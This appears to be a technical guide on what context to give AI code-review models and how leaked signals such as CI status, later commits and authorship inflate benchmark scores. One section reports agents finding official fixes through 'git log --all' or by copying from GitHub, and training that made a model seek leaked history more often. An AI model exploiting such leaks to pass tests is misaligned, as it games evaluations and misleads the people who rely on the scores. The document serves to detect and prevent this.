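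A bare verdict such as "approved" may affect a reviewer differently from a comment such as "zero still gets through", because it gives the reviewer nothing to test. Spadini and colleagues cite an observational study of two large open-source projects, which found a link between the share of reviewers who voted the same way as earlier reviewers and how prone the patch was to defects. They read this as a sign that visible information influences reviewers, but the study cannot show that the earlier votes caused the agreement. Shahriar and colleagues' experiments showed that telling a language model the result of an earlier check can shift its verdicts without improving them.

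### Predicting faults without reading the code

The strongest argument for showing a reviewer more history comes from defect prediction, a field older than language models. Researchers in this field estimate how likely a change is to cause a bug, usually from facts about the change and the people involved. In 2013, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues examined more than 250,000 changes in eleven projects for *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*. Their statistical models used 14 factors, including the size of the change, the number of files, how many developers had worked on those files before, how recently the files had last changed, and how many changes the author had made.

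On average, the models caught 64% of the changes that introduced defects, with a precision of 34%. In a typical open-source project in the study, developers made 9.4 changes a day, of which 1.9 were defective. The model would flag 3.4 changes a day, of which 1.3 would be defective. That is nearly twice the precision of picking changes at random, which is useful for deciding where to look first.

Even this use requires care. If a team had time to review only 20% of all changed lines and began with the changes most likely to be defective, it would find 5% of the defective changes in the open-source projects and 8% in the commercial ones, compared with 20% in a random order. A few of the riskiest changes were probably large enough to use up the available time. When Kamei and colleagues instead ranked changes by predicted risk per changed line, they found an average of 35% of the defective changes.

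Other studies also found strong signals in version history. In *Change Bursts as Defect Predictors*, Nagappan, Zeller and colleagues used bursts of repeated changes to identify the defect-prone components of Windows Vista with precision and recall above 90%. Their method predicted defects only for whole components, though, so a reviewer could not use it to tell which change was at fault.

A risk prediction does not identify a specific defect. Mara's change fixes a bug, which raises the estimated risk in the open-source projects Kamei and colleagues studied, and it touches few files, which lowers it. Neither fact would lead a reviewer to the invoice. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes LAPredict, a predictor that uses only the count of added lines, so it would give a correct change and a disastrous one the same score if both added the same number of lines.

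Predictors that do receive the code may not use it to work out what a change does. In *ReDef*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained four code models to recognise defective changes, then scrambled the input, for example by swapping the added and deleted lines. A model that relied on the meaning of the changes should have done much worse, but performance barely dropped. These models were older and mostly small, so the result may not hold for current reviewers, but it shows that a model can predict defects fairly well from superficial features.

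The defect labels used as correct answers in this field are also unreliable. Researchers commonly find a bug fix, use `git blame` to find the commit that last changed the repaired lines, and label that commit as defective. Nam and colleagues cite an evaluation in which only about half of the commits labelled this way had introduced the bug. Predictors also become less accurate as projects change, according to earlier work cited in *KG-Commit* (2026).

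A good risk score may not need author and history data. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) predicted which changes at Amazon's streaming service would cause incidents, using measurements of the code and the edit, plus a label for the type of change based on the commit message. On 2,980 commits, 149 of them risky, the best predictor had a recall of 79% and a precision of 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given the diff, the description, the same measurements and a few labelled examples, had a recall of 78% but a precision of only 16%. It flagged roughly 740 commits to catch about as many risky ones as the predictor caught by flagging 127. A newer model might do better, but there is little reason to ask a reviewer model for a risk estimate that a statistical program can supply with little computation.

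Kurup and colleagues intend their score to send risky changes to a human reviewer, not to block them. A team could use such a score, like an author's record, to decide how much review a change gets, but the score alone may not improve how anyone reads the change. *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis, Lin and colleagues, 2013) found no identifiable change in developers' behavior when Google deployed a bug-prediction algorithm across the company.

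### Late nights and Fridays

Timing is the weakest of the four kinds of history. Eyolfson, Tan and Lam studied the Linux kernel, the PostgreSQL database and the Xorg display server in *Correlations between Bugginess and Time-Based Commit Characteristics*. Developers later had to fix about a quarter of all commits. Commits between midnight and 4 a.m. were more likely than average to need fixing, and those between 8 a.m. and noon were less likely. Differences between weekdays were small and inconsistent in these three projects, although an earlier study had found that Friday commits were worse.

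Even the late-night effect doesn't help a reviewer know what to look for in the code. Tiredness may not be the cause, since people may do different work at night, such as urgent repairs. Commit times can also narrow down who the author is, because they reveal working hours and often a time zone.

Dates are useful to a reviewer only for showing whether a change is out of date. Suppose a colleague rewrote the invoice code after Mara started her work. A reviewer that reads only her older copy could miss a conflict with the new invoice rules. Comparing dates would hint at the problem, but reviewing her change merged with the current main code would expose it directly, with no dates in the review packet.

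### What a live reviewer has reason to keep

Automated reviewers should have access to the repository's earlier code during live review, preferably through a lookup they can use when the reason for a line is unclear. Putting large parts of the history into every prompt would risk obscuring the change with unrelated material.

Past comments from the same repository are worth trying, especially if the team wants the reviewer to enforce its conventions. It is sensible to start with one or two that closely match the change under review. Developers may act on more comments simply because the comments suit their taste, so the team should check whether the past comments help the reviewer find known defects.

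When an automated reviewer looks at a pull request again, it should have the text of earlier findings and the author's replies, but not the "resolved" marks or the previous verdict. As with test output, it could first judge the new version without the findings and replies, then check each earlier finding against the code. This takes an extra model call, so a team might do it only for changes where a missed defect would do serious harm.

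Commit dates and risk scores can stay out of the review packet altogether.

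## How leaked signals inflate benchmark accuracy

Suppose that in 2029 somebody builds a benchmark from old pull requests that includes Mara's free-shipping change. When Mara opened the pull request, nobody knew that the invoices would be wrong. By 2029 several of the project's records may show the error, and a reviewer model that finds any of them can give the right verdict without reading the diff.

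| Record | What it might contain |
|---|---|
| Later commits | A repair to the invoice file two weeks after the merge |
| Comments | "This broke the invoices", with a link to a customer's complaint |
| Title and description | A line that Mara added afterwards, pointing to the repair |
| Merge status | Whether, when and by whom the change was merged |
| The model's memory | Any of the above, if the project is public and the model trained on it |

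None of this exists during live review, so removing it from a benchmark withholds nothing a working reviewer would have had. CI status and the author's name are harder cases because a live reviewer could legitimately see them. In a benchmark, they can predict the recorded outcome so well that the score is a poor measure of the reviewer's judgment of code.

### A rule that never reads the code

In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 pull requests, maintainers merged 700 and closed 300. CI passed for 95% of the merged ones (665) and half of the closed ones (150). The reviewer model must predict which ones the maintainers merged. A rule that predicts a merge whenever CI passed is right about the 665 merged requests that passed and the 150 closed requests that failed, so it scores 81.5% without using the code itself.

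Another reviewer, which sees only the code, approves 75% of the merged changes and rejects 65% of the others, whether or not they passed CI.

| | Accuracy, all 1,000 | Balanced accuracy, all 1,000 | Accuracy, passing changes only | Balanced accuracy, passing changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "merge" | 70.0% | 50.0% | 81.6% | 50.0% |
| "Passed means merge" | 81.5% | 72.5% | 81.6% | 50.0% |
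| Reviewer that reads the code | 72.0% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 70.0% |

On the full set, the rule beats the reviewer on both measures. If the benchmark keeps only the 815 changes that passed CI, the rule predicts a merge for every change, and its balanced accuracy falls to 50%. Its plain accuracy barely changes, because maintainers merged 82% of the remaining changes. Plain accuracy alone would therefore suggest that the filter made no difference.

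Filtering out changes that fail the tests is more thorough than hiding the CI status, which a reviewer may be able to recover by running the tests. The benchmark then no longer measures how the reviewer handles failing changes, although in live use the tests catch those anyway. A real reviewer's 70% score would probably fall too, because the defects that tests miss tend to be harder for reviewers to find.

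### Predicting a merge from what came after it

Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, set out to predict merges from what maintainers can see when a pull request arrives. They excluded comments, CI results, later commits and merge dates. Their best model reached an F1 score of 0.958, which sounds excellent. F1 combines precision and recall:

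F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Maintainers had merged 91.8% of these pull requests, so predicting "merged" every time gives a precision of 0.918, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.957. A better measure of what the model adds is its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen merged pull request above a randomly chosen unmerged one. That was 0.676, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the information available at the start is only weakly predictive.

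Information that becomes available only after a pull request is opened can greatly inflate a model's measured accuracy. Pansuriya and colleagues cite an earlier merge predictor by Dey and Mockus that had an AUC of 0.94 with all its features and 0.77 without those that change after the pull request is opened.

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, also took their data from the AIDev collection. They wanted to explain merges rather than forecast them, so they included the reviews and the identity of the person who merged each change. Their AUC was 0.878 for pull requests by people and 0.960 for those by coding agents. Their samples and methods differ from those of Pansuriya and colleagues, so the gap between the two sets of figures is only suggestive.

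One field in Yoshioka and colleagues' models records whether the author also merged the change. When it was true, the odds of a merge were about 219 times as high for human authors and 5,419 times as high for agents. If the odds were otherwise even, a factor of 219 would raise the chance of a merge from 50% to 99.5%. The field mostly identifies people who have permission to merge and use it on their own work, as happened in 58% of the merged human pull requests. It contains no information about the code. Yoshioka and colleagues also counted pull requests that were still open as unmerged, and the field cannot be true for these because no one has merged them.

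A benchmark can leak a pull request's outcome even if it omits the word "merged". Showing both the author and the person who closed the pull request may be enough. The author's name alone could help a model that has learned which contributors usually merge their own changes.

Summary statistics can also leak answers. Kang, Aw and Lo (2022) re-examined classifiers that earlier studies had reported to be almost perfect at separating real problems from false alarms in static analysis warnings. Some of the classifiers' inputs gave the share of real problems among warnings in the same part of the code, and the calculation of those shares included the answers the classifiers had to predict. Many test warnings also appeared in the training data. Once Kang and colleagues removed the leaked features and the duplicates, accuracy fell sharply. A review packet would have the same fault if it gave a file's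 past bug count and that count included the bug under review.

### A benchmark in which everything builds

*MATHLIBPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) presents the most careful published merge benchmark with the obvious signals removed. Mathlib is the main shared library of mathematics in Lean. When a change to Mathlib builds, the computer has checked every proof, so reviewers are left to judge whether the change is clearly named, documented, general enough and consistent with the rest of the library.

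The benchmark contains 15,895 snapshots from 12,063 of the 33,444 pull requests that Mathlib had closed by 5 April 2026. Each snapshot is the state of a pull request at one commit, and every snapshot builds. The 11,409 "merge-ready" snapshots are the versions that Mathlib accepted. Of the other 4,486, 3,687 are earlier versions that the author revised before acceptance, and 799 come from pull requests that Mathlib never merged. Always answering "merge-ready" would give an accuracy of 72% and a balanced accuracy of 50%.

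Records of past builds cover only part of Mathlib's history, so the unaccepted snapshots all come from that period. Xie and colleagues dropped accepted snapshots from before it. Otherwise a model might have recognised accepted code by its age, for instance from names that the library no longer uses. The cutoff gives both groups the same starting date, but they may still be spread differently over the following months.

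Xie and colleagues tested two coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 500 accepted and 500 unaccepted snapshots of Mathlib pull requests at each of three stages. In the first stage, the agents received the diff, the changed files and digests of Mathlib's guidelines. The second stage added the results of automatic checks of things like style and documentation, and the third added the pull request's title and description. The agents could read the repository but not its Git history or the web. The review packet contained no reviewers' comments or discussion, and the prompt told the models to ignore CI status, authorship and the eventual outcome.

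| Snapshots judged correctly | Code and guidelines | Plus automatic checks | Plus title and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, accepted | 91.6% | 91.4% | 92.0% |
| Codex, unaccepted | 14.6% | 9.4% | 12.0% |
| Claude Code, accepted | 29.8% | 36.6% | 38.0% |
| Claude Code, unaccepted | 14.0% | 10.6% | 12.0% |

The extra context made no clear difference to Codex, whose balanced accuracy in the last stage was 52%. Claude Code's figures are low partly because Xie and colleagues counted every unusable or undecided answer as wrong. About half of its answers were unusable, mostly because it ran out of time or returned badly formatted output.

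In the last stage, Codex could tell the two groups apart a little, but it rarely rejected a snapshot. It rejected 83 of the 1,000, and 60 of those rejections were right. That is a recall of 12% and a false positive rate of about 5%, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.5. GPT-5.4 ran with its reasoning switched off, and newer models have since replaced both models tested, so the result is better evidence of what a clean benchmark looks like than of what reviewers can do today.

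Xie and colleagues also compared 12 correct rejections with what the human reviewers had said. Codex identified the reviewers' concern in two of its three cases and part of it in the third. Claude Code identified part of it in all three of its cases. The other six rejections, by two models from the DeepSeek and Goedel families, were either unrelated to the documented concerns or unsupported by them. A benchmark that scores only the verdict would give all 12 full credit.

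### Traces of how the two groups were collected

Even a benchmark without comments or CI results can leak if its builders prepared the accepted and unaccepted items differently. MathlibPR has several such differences.

For each unaccepted snapshot, Xie and colleagues computed a diff of all the changes since the pull request's branch split from the main code. For each accepted one, they used the patch that Mathlib added to the main code. Both diffs should contain the same kind of information, but small differences in layout or extent could distinguish accepted snapshots from unaccepted ones.

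Some accepted snapshots had no surviving records of automatic style checks, so Xie and colleagues ran a style checker themselves and marked the output with a header such as `source=local_lint_style`. In the second and third stages, that header appears only on accepted snapshots. A general-purpose model that reviews each snapshot in a fresh session can't learn that the header indicates acceptance, but a model trained on the benchmark could learn it quickly. Xie and colleagues suggest using the data to train reward models, which score another model's output during its training.

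The titles and descriptions are a smaller risk than they seem. Each pull request has one title and description, so an early version and the accepted version share them, and a giveaway such as "closed as duplicate" could expose only the 799 snapshots from pull requests that never merged. But if the author updated the description later, it may mention a theorem missing from the early version. Xie and colleagues don't report whether the titles and descriptions date from before the outcome.

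One result suggests that the early and accepted versions of pull requests differ in some visible way. Xie and colleagues had a mid-sized DeepSeek model score both versions of the same pull request. Given only the code and guidelines, it scored the accepted version higher 38% of the time (counting ties as half). Over 3,563 pairs, that is too far below 50% to be explained by chance. The difference could be genuine, for example if revision made the code longer and the model gave longer code lower scores, or it could come from the way the diffs were made. A trained classifier could use this signal just as well as one that favored the accepted version. With the automatic checks added, the figure rose to 52.5%, but the experiment cannot show whether the content of the checks or their format was responsible.

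Leaks of this kind can raise scores, so they would be a reason to doubt a very high score from a later model, but they don't cast doubt on the tested agents' poor results. Producing every diff with the same command and running the same style checker on every snapshot would remove most of the uncertainty.

### Later commits in SWE-bench

SWE-bench and its successors test agents that write patches, not reviewers, but they show how a repository's commit history can reveal the answer to a benchmark task. In 2025, users discovered that the copies of projects supplied with SWE-bench included commits made after the issue the agent had to solve. Some agents found the official fix with `git log --all`, which lists commits from every branch. In one run, an agent working on pytest, a testing tool, noted that later versions had already fixed the bug and decided to apply the same fix.

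The maintainers said their code for hiding later commits had not worked, and they released new copies without the relevant commits. They believed the flaw had affected a tiny fraction of runs, mostly by recent models, but they had searched only briefly and had no automatic way to check old runs.

*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured the effect on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor with the same flaw. Removing the later commits lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.5% to 50.6%, GPT-5.4's by 3.3 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.7 points. The leak therefore also distorted comparisons between models, since those that looked through the history more gained more from it.

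Two Qwen models instructed to "inspect git history" scored 17 and 21 points higher with the leak than without it. This complicates testing, because looking up old commits is a good habit in live review but reveals the answer on an uncleaned benchmark.

Training can make a model more likely to look at later commits. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B, an open model, trained on uncleaned copies and earned rewards for solving the issues. As training went on, the model tried to look at later commits more often, as measured by searching its commands for phrases such as `git log --all`. A model that has learned to do this can also search the history in a new benchmark without being told to.

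Cleaning the history is not enough if the agent can go online. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model had copied the official solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The model could therefore solve about two thirds of them without copying, and copying had produced a false success on the rest. Bad luck on the second attempt may explain some of those failures, but probably not many. In another repair of the same benchmark, cited in the paper, blocking leaks turned 186 of a model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

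The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the model developer Poolside, found that all four of the agent benchmarks it used were open to cheating through leaked history or web searches. Models can still score highly without leaks. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of 642 tasks on Dan and colleagues' repaired version, which had no later commits and allowed no connection except to the model itself.

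Finding the official fix would have a more mixed effect on a reviewer model. The reviewer could compare the proposed patch with the fix and notice what is missing, which would raise its recall. It might also reject a sound patch only because it solves the problem differently. In both cases, the score would reflect the comparison rather than the reviewer's judgment of the patch.

### Descriptions written with hindsight

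The text of a task can also reveal the answer. Dan and colleagues repaired 18 tasks and discarded four because the instructions revealed the solution or details of the tests. The original instructions for one repaired task specified the function to change and the block of code inside it. The new instructions describe only how the program should behave when decryption fails.

Issues and descriptions can also leak information, less obviously, if people edited them after the fix and added what they learned from it. *Autonomous Code Review* (Shakhabov, 2026) applied a strict rule to 12 old GitHub issues. The models received only an issue's title if anyone had updated its text after the pull request that resolved it. Otherwise they received the text, up to a length limit. Nine of the 12 issues were reduced to a title.

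In each run, one model wrote a patch, a model from another company reviewed it, and the first model could then revise it. Shakhabov used GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in both roles and checked the patches with tests that neither model could see.

| Input | Planned runs | Completed runs | Patches that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 36 | 30 | 0 |
| Title and text | 12 | 10 | 4 |

All four successes came from two issues, and all four patches had passed before the review. Shakhabov warns that the issues with text may have been easier. The models also worked under tight limits on length and number of steps. Still, an issue's title alone often doesn't show what the code should do, and a reviewer cannot fairly judge a patch against requirements it has never seen. Because 36 of the 40 completed runs failed both before and after review, the experiment had little chance of showing whether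 review helps.

The rule prevents hindsight from raising a model's score, but it can also lower the score for reasons unrelated to the model's ability. Using the description as it stood before the fix would avoid both problems, and GitHub usually keeps earlier versions of edited descriptions. If no earlier version survives, leaving the item out may be better than testing models on the title alone.

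### Outcomes in the model's memory

Stripping every leaked signal from a review packet does not remove what the model learned in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that, for certain tasks, every leading model it tested could reproduce either the official fix or exact details of the problem statement, so all of them had seen at least some of the material before.

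A reviewer model might remember that maintainers rejected a particular change, but general familiarity with accepted code could matter more. Accepted code becomes part of every later copy of a project, so a model may train on it many times. A rejected version usually remains only on its pull request's page. The model may then favor the accepted version simply because it is familiar. MathlibPR shows no sign of this. Goedel-Prover, which had trained on Mathlib, preferred the accepted version in only 28% of pairs when given the code and guidelines. However, it gave usable scores for just 610 of the 3,687 pairs, so this is weak evidence.

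Researchers usually look for memorisation by comparing a model's results on items from before and after the end of its training. *LLM-Driven Collaborative Model for Untangling Commits via Explicit and Implicit Dependency Reasoning* (Hou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) did this for a related task, splitting a commit that mixes unrelated changes into its parts. They collected 300 new examples from after the release of DeepSeek-V3 and tested the model alone and in a system of three cooperating agents.

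| | Original examples | Examples from after the release |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, C# | 60% | 57% |
| Model alone, Java | 59% | 55% |
| Three agents, C# | 72% | 70% |
| Three agents, Java | 69% | 66% |

Hou and colleagues conclude that the performance comes from reasoning rather than memory. Performance fell only slightly, but it fell in all four cases, and with only 300 new examples across two languages, each figure is uncertain by several points. Memory was also unlikely to help much here, because the researchers made the mixed commits by combining real ones. A pull request's outcome would be easier for a model to memorize, and no published comparison of this kind seems to cover review verdicts.

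Such a comparison needs care because newer pull requests may be harder or easier than older ones. Suppose a reviewer scores 80% on pull requests from before its training cutoff and 70% on later ones. Testing an older model, whose training ended before either group was written, can help explain the drop. If the older model also does ten points worse on the later group, the later pull requests are probably just harder. If it does equally well on both, memorisation is the more likely explanation.

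Testing on private code avoids much of the problem. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, prefers tests built from private repositories, partly because agents can then use their tools as they would in real work. A reviewer tested this way could keep its web access because the answers are not public. However, outsiders cannot inspect a private benchmark for other leaks, such as differences in how its builders collected the good and bad changes.

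## Ways of withholding the information

Suppose Mara's team wants to keep the CI result from its reviewer model. The team can leave the status in the prompt and tell the model to ignore it, delete the status from the input, or block the tools that could fetch it. An instruction takes a minute to write and breaks nothing, but the status is still in the model's input. Deletion and blocking each fail without the other. If the team deletes the status but the model can call GitHub's `pull_request_read`, the model can retrieve it with one call. If the team blocks that tool but leaves "all tests pass" in Mara's description, the result still reaches the model.

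### Why an instruction is not enough

Shahriar and colleagues found that telling models to ignore metadata helped some, barely helped others and made one worse. Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) found in *When AI Agrees Too Much* that redacting the metadata restored detection wherever misleading descriptions had suppressed it.

Experiments outside code review have had similar results. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) asked models to mark answers from 0 to 5 and showed them an earlier score, which was actually a random number below the pass mark. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports that the models' marks moved towards the earlier score, and that telling them to disregard the metadata did not remove the effect. It also cites a case in which models often ignored a wrong reference answer, so a signal's influence depends on the task and on the signal's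 form.

*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) measured how close an instruction brings a model to the answer it would have given without the information. The study used 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Each model answered with the person's race and gender stated, and again with both removed. The table gives the average distance between the two answers in log-odds. A distance of 1.34 means the odds of a "yes" changed by a factor of about four.

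| What the model received | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Race and gender, no instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| The same, told not to discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| The same, told to ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| The same, told to answer as if it didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| The full case, followed by a redacted copy to judge instead | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models' answers further from their blind answers. The instructions did reduce average favouritism towards particular groups, so a team that checked only averages might have thought they worked. But telling the models to ignore race and gender also made them more likely to say yes overall. An instruction to ignore a failed build could similarly change how often a reviewer flags code.

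The successful method was to give the redacted case to a copy of the model that had never seen the original. Both models are now old, and judging loan applicants is very different from judging code, so newer reviewers may be better at following instructions to ignore information. But that would be hard to tell from their explanations. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that models often changed their verdicts in response to cues about a text's source or age without mentioning those cues, so a review may likewise depend on the CI status without mentioning it.

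More specific instructions have not done much better in code review. Liu and Gao told a model to treat a tool's notes as unverified and to quote the code before relying on any of them. The model's recall under false assurances rose by 11 percentage points, which could be due to chance. An instruction still makes sense as a backup, especially where the signal is in the line under review and nobody can remove it.

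### Stripping a pull request, step by step

The procedure below is strict enough for a benchmark. A team reviewing live changes can skip steps that remove information it wants the reviewer to have.

The first step is to list what the reviewer may receive. A reasonable list contains the purpose of the change, the code before and after it, the project's coding guidelines, and the tools needed to search, build and run the code. Everything else is withheld by default. This is safer than listing what to remove, which is easier at first but lets information through unnoticed when the platform adds a new field or a developer pastes a CI log somewhere unexpected.

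A short list may also improve the verdicts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that only the source material behind a model's output helped another model catch errors in it. Among the substitutes for that material, the one that looked most helpful did the most harm. Burying the right source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points.

Next, the team's software exports the code from two commits, the one where Mara's branch split from the main code ("before") and the latest one on her branch ("after"). Git's `archive` command copies the files without the history. Running it on a tree, Git's record of the files alone, is safer than running it on a commit. When run on a commit, it stamps every file with the commit's date, can write the commit's ID into the archive, and in some projects fills in placeholders with details such as the author's name.

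The software then creates an empty repository and commits the "before" version once, with a placeholder author, a fixed date and a message such as "Base version". It replaces the files with the "after" version and stages the result without committing it. `git diff --cached` now shows Mara's edit, and `git log` shows one uninformative entry. Deleting commits from a copy of the real repository is riskier, because they can still be accessible through tags, other branches and Git's log of recent positions. In live review, the team can add a history lookup that leaves out names and dates.

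The exported files still need cleaning. Before discarding the real history, the software can extract every name, username and email address from it and search the files for each. Places to check include:

- co-author lines, which coding agents sometimes add to descriptions as well as commit messages
- ownership files such as `CODEOWNERS` and `AUTHORS`
- name headers such as `@author Mara`
- status badges, the small images on a project's front page that show the latest CI result
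- saved test logs and caches (pytest, for example, keeps a list of the tests that failed last time).

Replacing a name with a placeholder is better than deleting its line, because it keeps the line numbers the same, so the reviewer's comments still point to the right place. Somebody has to check the matches by hand, since a search for a developer called Mark will also find function names that contain "mark".

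Environment variables, the settings a program inherits from the system that starts it, are easy to overlook. GitHub's CI service sets one called `GITHUB_ACTOR` to the account that started the run and another to the branch name, which may include the author's name, as in `mara/free-shipping`. The team should start the reviewer with an empty environment and add only the variables the build requires.

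The last step is to block the reviewer's access to the web and GitHub. The team installs the project's dependencies in advance, then runs the reviewer in a container that can connect only to the model. MathlibPR similarly kept its agents off the web. The reviewer gets no GitHub credentials. Because the `pull_request_read` tool returns the CI status as well as the diff, the simplest approach is to leave out the tool and supply the diff as a file. A separate program with credentials can post the finished review.

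For a benchmark, the team should also save each finished packet so that every model reads the same material. Kumar did this with three fixed versions of each pull request.

### Mara's packet before and after

| Part of the packet | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Free shipping at exactly 50 euros | Unchanged |
| Description | "Customers who spend exactly 50 euros should get free shipping. Updated the old test. All tests pass now." | "Customers who spend exactly 50 euros should get free shipping." |
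| Author | Mara, with her email address | Absent |
| Branch | `mara/free-shipping` | `change` |
| History | Every commit since the project began, including "Fix failing test" | One commit, "Base version" |
| CI status | Failed on the first commit, passed on the second | Absent |
| Diff | The new comparison and the corrected test | Unchanged |
| A nearby comment | `TODO(mara): ask accounting` | `TODO(PERSON_1): ask accounting` |
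| Other files | The whole project, with `CODEOWNERS` and a CI badge | The whole project without those two |
| Tools | File search, test runner, GitHub, web browser | File search, test runner |

The invoice file is still there, so the reviewer can find the bug, which it could not do from the diff alone.

### Text that mixes purpose with results

Mara's description is easy to split because each sentence covers only one thing. *The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) collected advice on writing descriptions and found eight recommended elements, including the purpose of the change and how the author tested it. In about 80,000 pull requests from 156 projects, roughly 55% of descriptions stated the purpose. Only about 14% of the pull requests with tests mentioned them in the description. The sample came from an archive that ends in 2019.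 Since then, coding agents, which tend to list the tests they have run, have probably made it more common for descriptions to include both purpose and testing.

A description form with separate boxes for purpose and testing would let the software remove the testing box and keep the purpose. GitHub supports such templates, but earlier research that Pirouzkhah and colleagues cite found them in only about 1.2% of repositories. Without a template, a second model can mark sentences about test results for deletion. Asking it to keep only the reason for the change is riskier. When Pirouzkhah and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B identify the elements of a description, its precision averaged 0.85 but was 0.30 for the reason behind the change.

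An advantage of deleting whole sentences is that the rest stays in the author's own words. But a sentence such as "Fixes the rounding error that broke last night's build" states both a purpose and a CI result, so someone has to rewrite it as "Fixes a rounding error". If a model does the rewriting, its output needs checking. In Christian and Mazor's experiments, models could write a redacted version of a case for blind copies of themselves. GPT-4.1 never mentioned race or gender outright, but when told to ignore them, it left a pronoun such as "he" or "she" in a third of its versions.

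### Test files and copyright lines

Test files should nearly always stay in the packet. They are part of the code under review, they document what the program should do, and a wrong test is itself a defect. They also carry traces of past results: Mara's corrected test suggests that the old one failed, and an `xfail` label marks a test that its author expects to fail. Removing these traces would hide part of the change, so a team that keeps the tests has to accept that the reviewer can guess some of the CI history. In a benchmark built from old pull requests, however, tests written later for the repair should be left out, because they may describe the bug exactly. Exporting only the two versions from the pull request excludes them.

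Copyright notices name people or companies, usually with a year. A notice that names the company that owns the whole project can stay, because it doesn't identify the change's author. If a notice names an individual, a placeholder can replace the name, but the rest should remain because it may be the reviewer's only clue that someone copied the file from another project whose licence forbids such use.

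### Verdict first, metadata second

A team can withhold metadata temporarily. In staged disclosure, the model gives a verdict without the metadata, then sees it and may revise the verdict. This applies the order suggested earlier for test output to any metadata.

The practice comes from forensic science. In an early experiment described in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments of the same prints after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry pointed to circular reasoning, in which the suspect's print influenced what examiners saw in the one from the scene. Partly in response, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on working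 in a fixed order, according to *Biased and Biasing*. The general method, linear sequential unmasking, requires examiners to analyse the evidence before they see the suspect's material.

An expanded version covers other kinds of information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that, under this version, experts see only what is relevant to their task. They see the evidence itself first, then the rest in an order that favours objective, relevant information unlikely to bias them. For Mara's change, the reviewer would see the code and its purpose first, then the test output, and her name last or not at all.

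Some forensic examiners object to withholding context, saying that context makes their decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* answers this persistent objection with a mathematical model by Bill Thompson. In that model, irrelevant information that makes examiners more willing to declare a match can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. The objection is stronger in code review, because test results are often relevant to whether code is sound.

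A fixed order does not always protect the final judgment. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants decided how people with a single gunshot wound had died. Those who saw the autopsy first still changed their conclusions to fit the context once they learned it. The researchers suggest that the order matters little when the physical evidence is weak, as it was here, or when it is already clear. A reviewer that is unsure about a diff may likewise abandon its first verdict after seeing that the build passed. The main benefit of the fixed order is then that the team has a record of the first verdict.

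Few trials have used language models. In Liu and Gao's, the verdict-first order that made true notes more useful raised recall under false assurances by only 5 points. Having a separate call check the notes first raised it by 13. In another of Christian and Mazor's experiments, models knew which party to a dispute was the user and also received the answer of a blind copy. Seeing this answer reduced GPT-4.1's bias but did not remove it. The model adopted the blind answer 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it did not.

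The second stage must include the code. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 chose between pairs of text answers. Agreement with human preferences was 4 to 6 points lower when one call wrote down the evidence and a second call chose from those notes alone than when a single call listed the evidence and then chose. The notes probably left out distinctions that the second call could not recover. A reviewer that reads a failed test's output needs to go back to the code for the same reason.

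The software should store the first verdict where the model cannot change it. If the model later withdraws a finding, the software could also require it to give a reason from the code or the log, other than that the tests passed.

### What removal costs

The most serious drawback is losing the author's intent. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, İçöz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 492 short machine-written programs, with and without a description of the problem each should solve. With descriptions, GPT-4o judged 68.5% of the programs correctly and Gemini 63.9%. Without them, both did worse, and Gemini's suggestions broke correct programs 23.8% of the time instead of 13.5%. Both models are old, and the descriptions were complete specifications, which few pull requests have. But even for a current model, the code alone doesn't show that Mara's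 shop is supposed to offer free shipping at exactly 50 euros.

That is why the sample packet keeps the title and the first sentence. The reviewer prompt printed in *AACR-Bench* also includes the title and description to convey the author's intent. An earlier study cited by Pirouzkhah and colleagues found that about a third of pull requests had no description. In such cases, the commit messages may be the only statement of purpose, and the team then has to copy the purpose from them, or from the linked issue, before discarding the messages.

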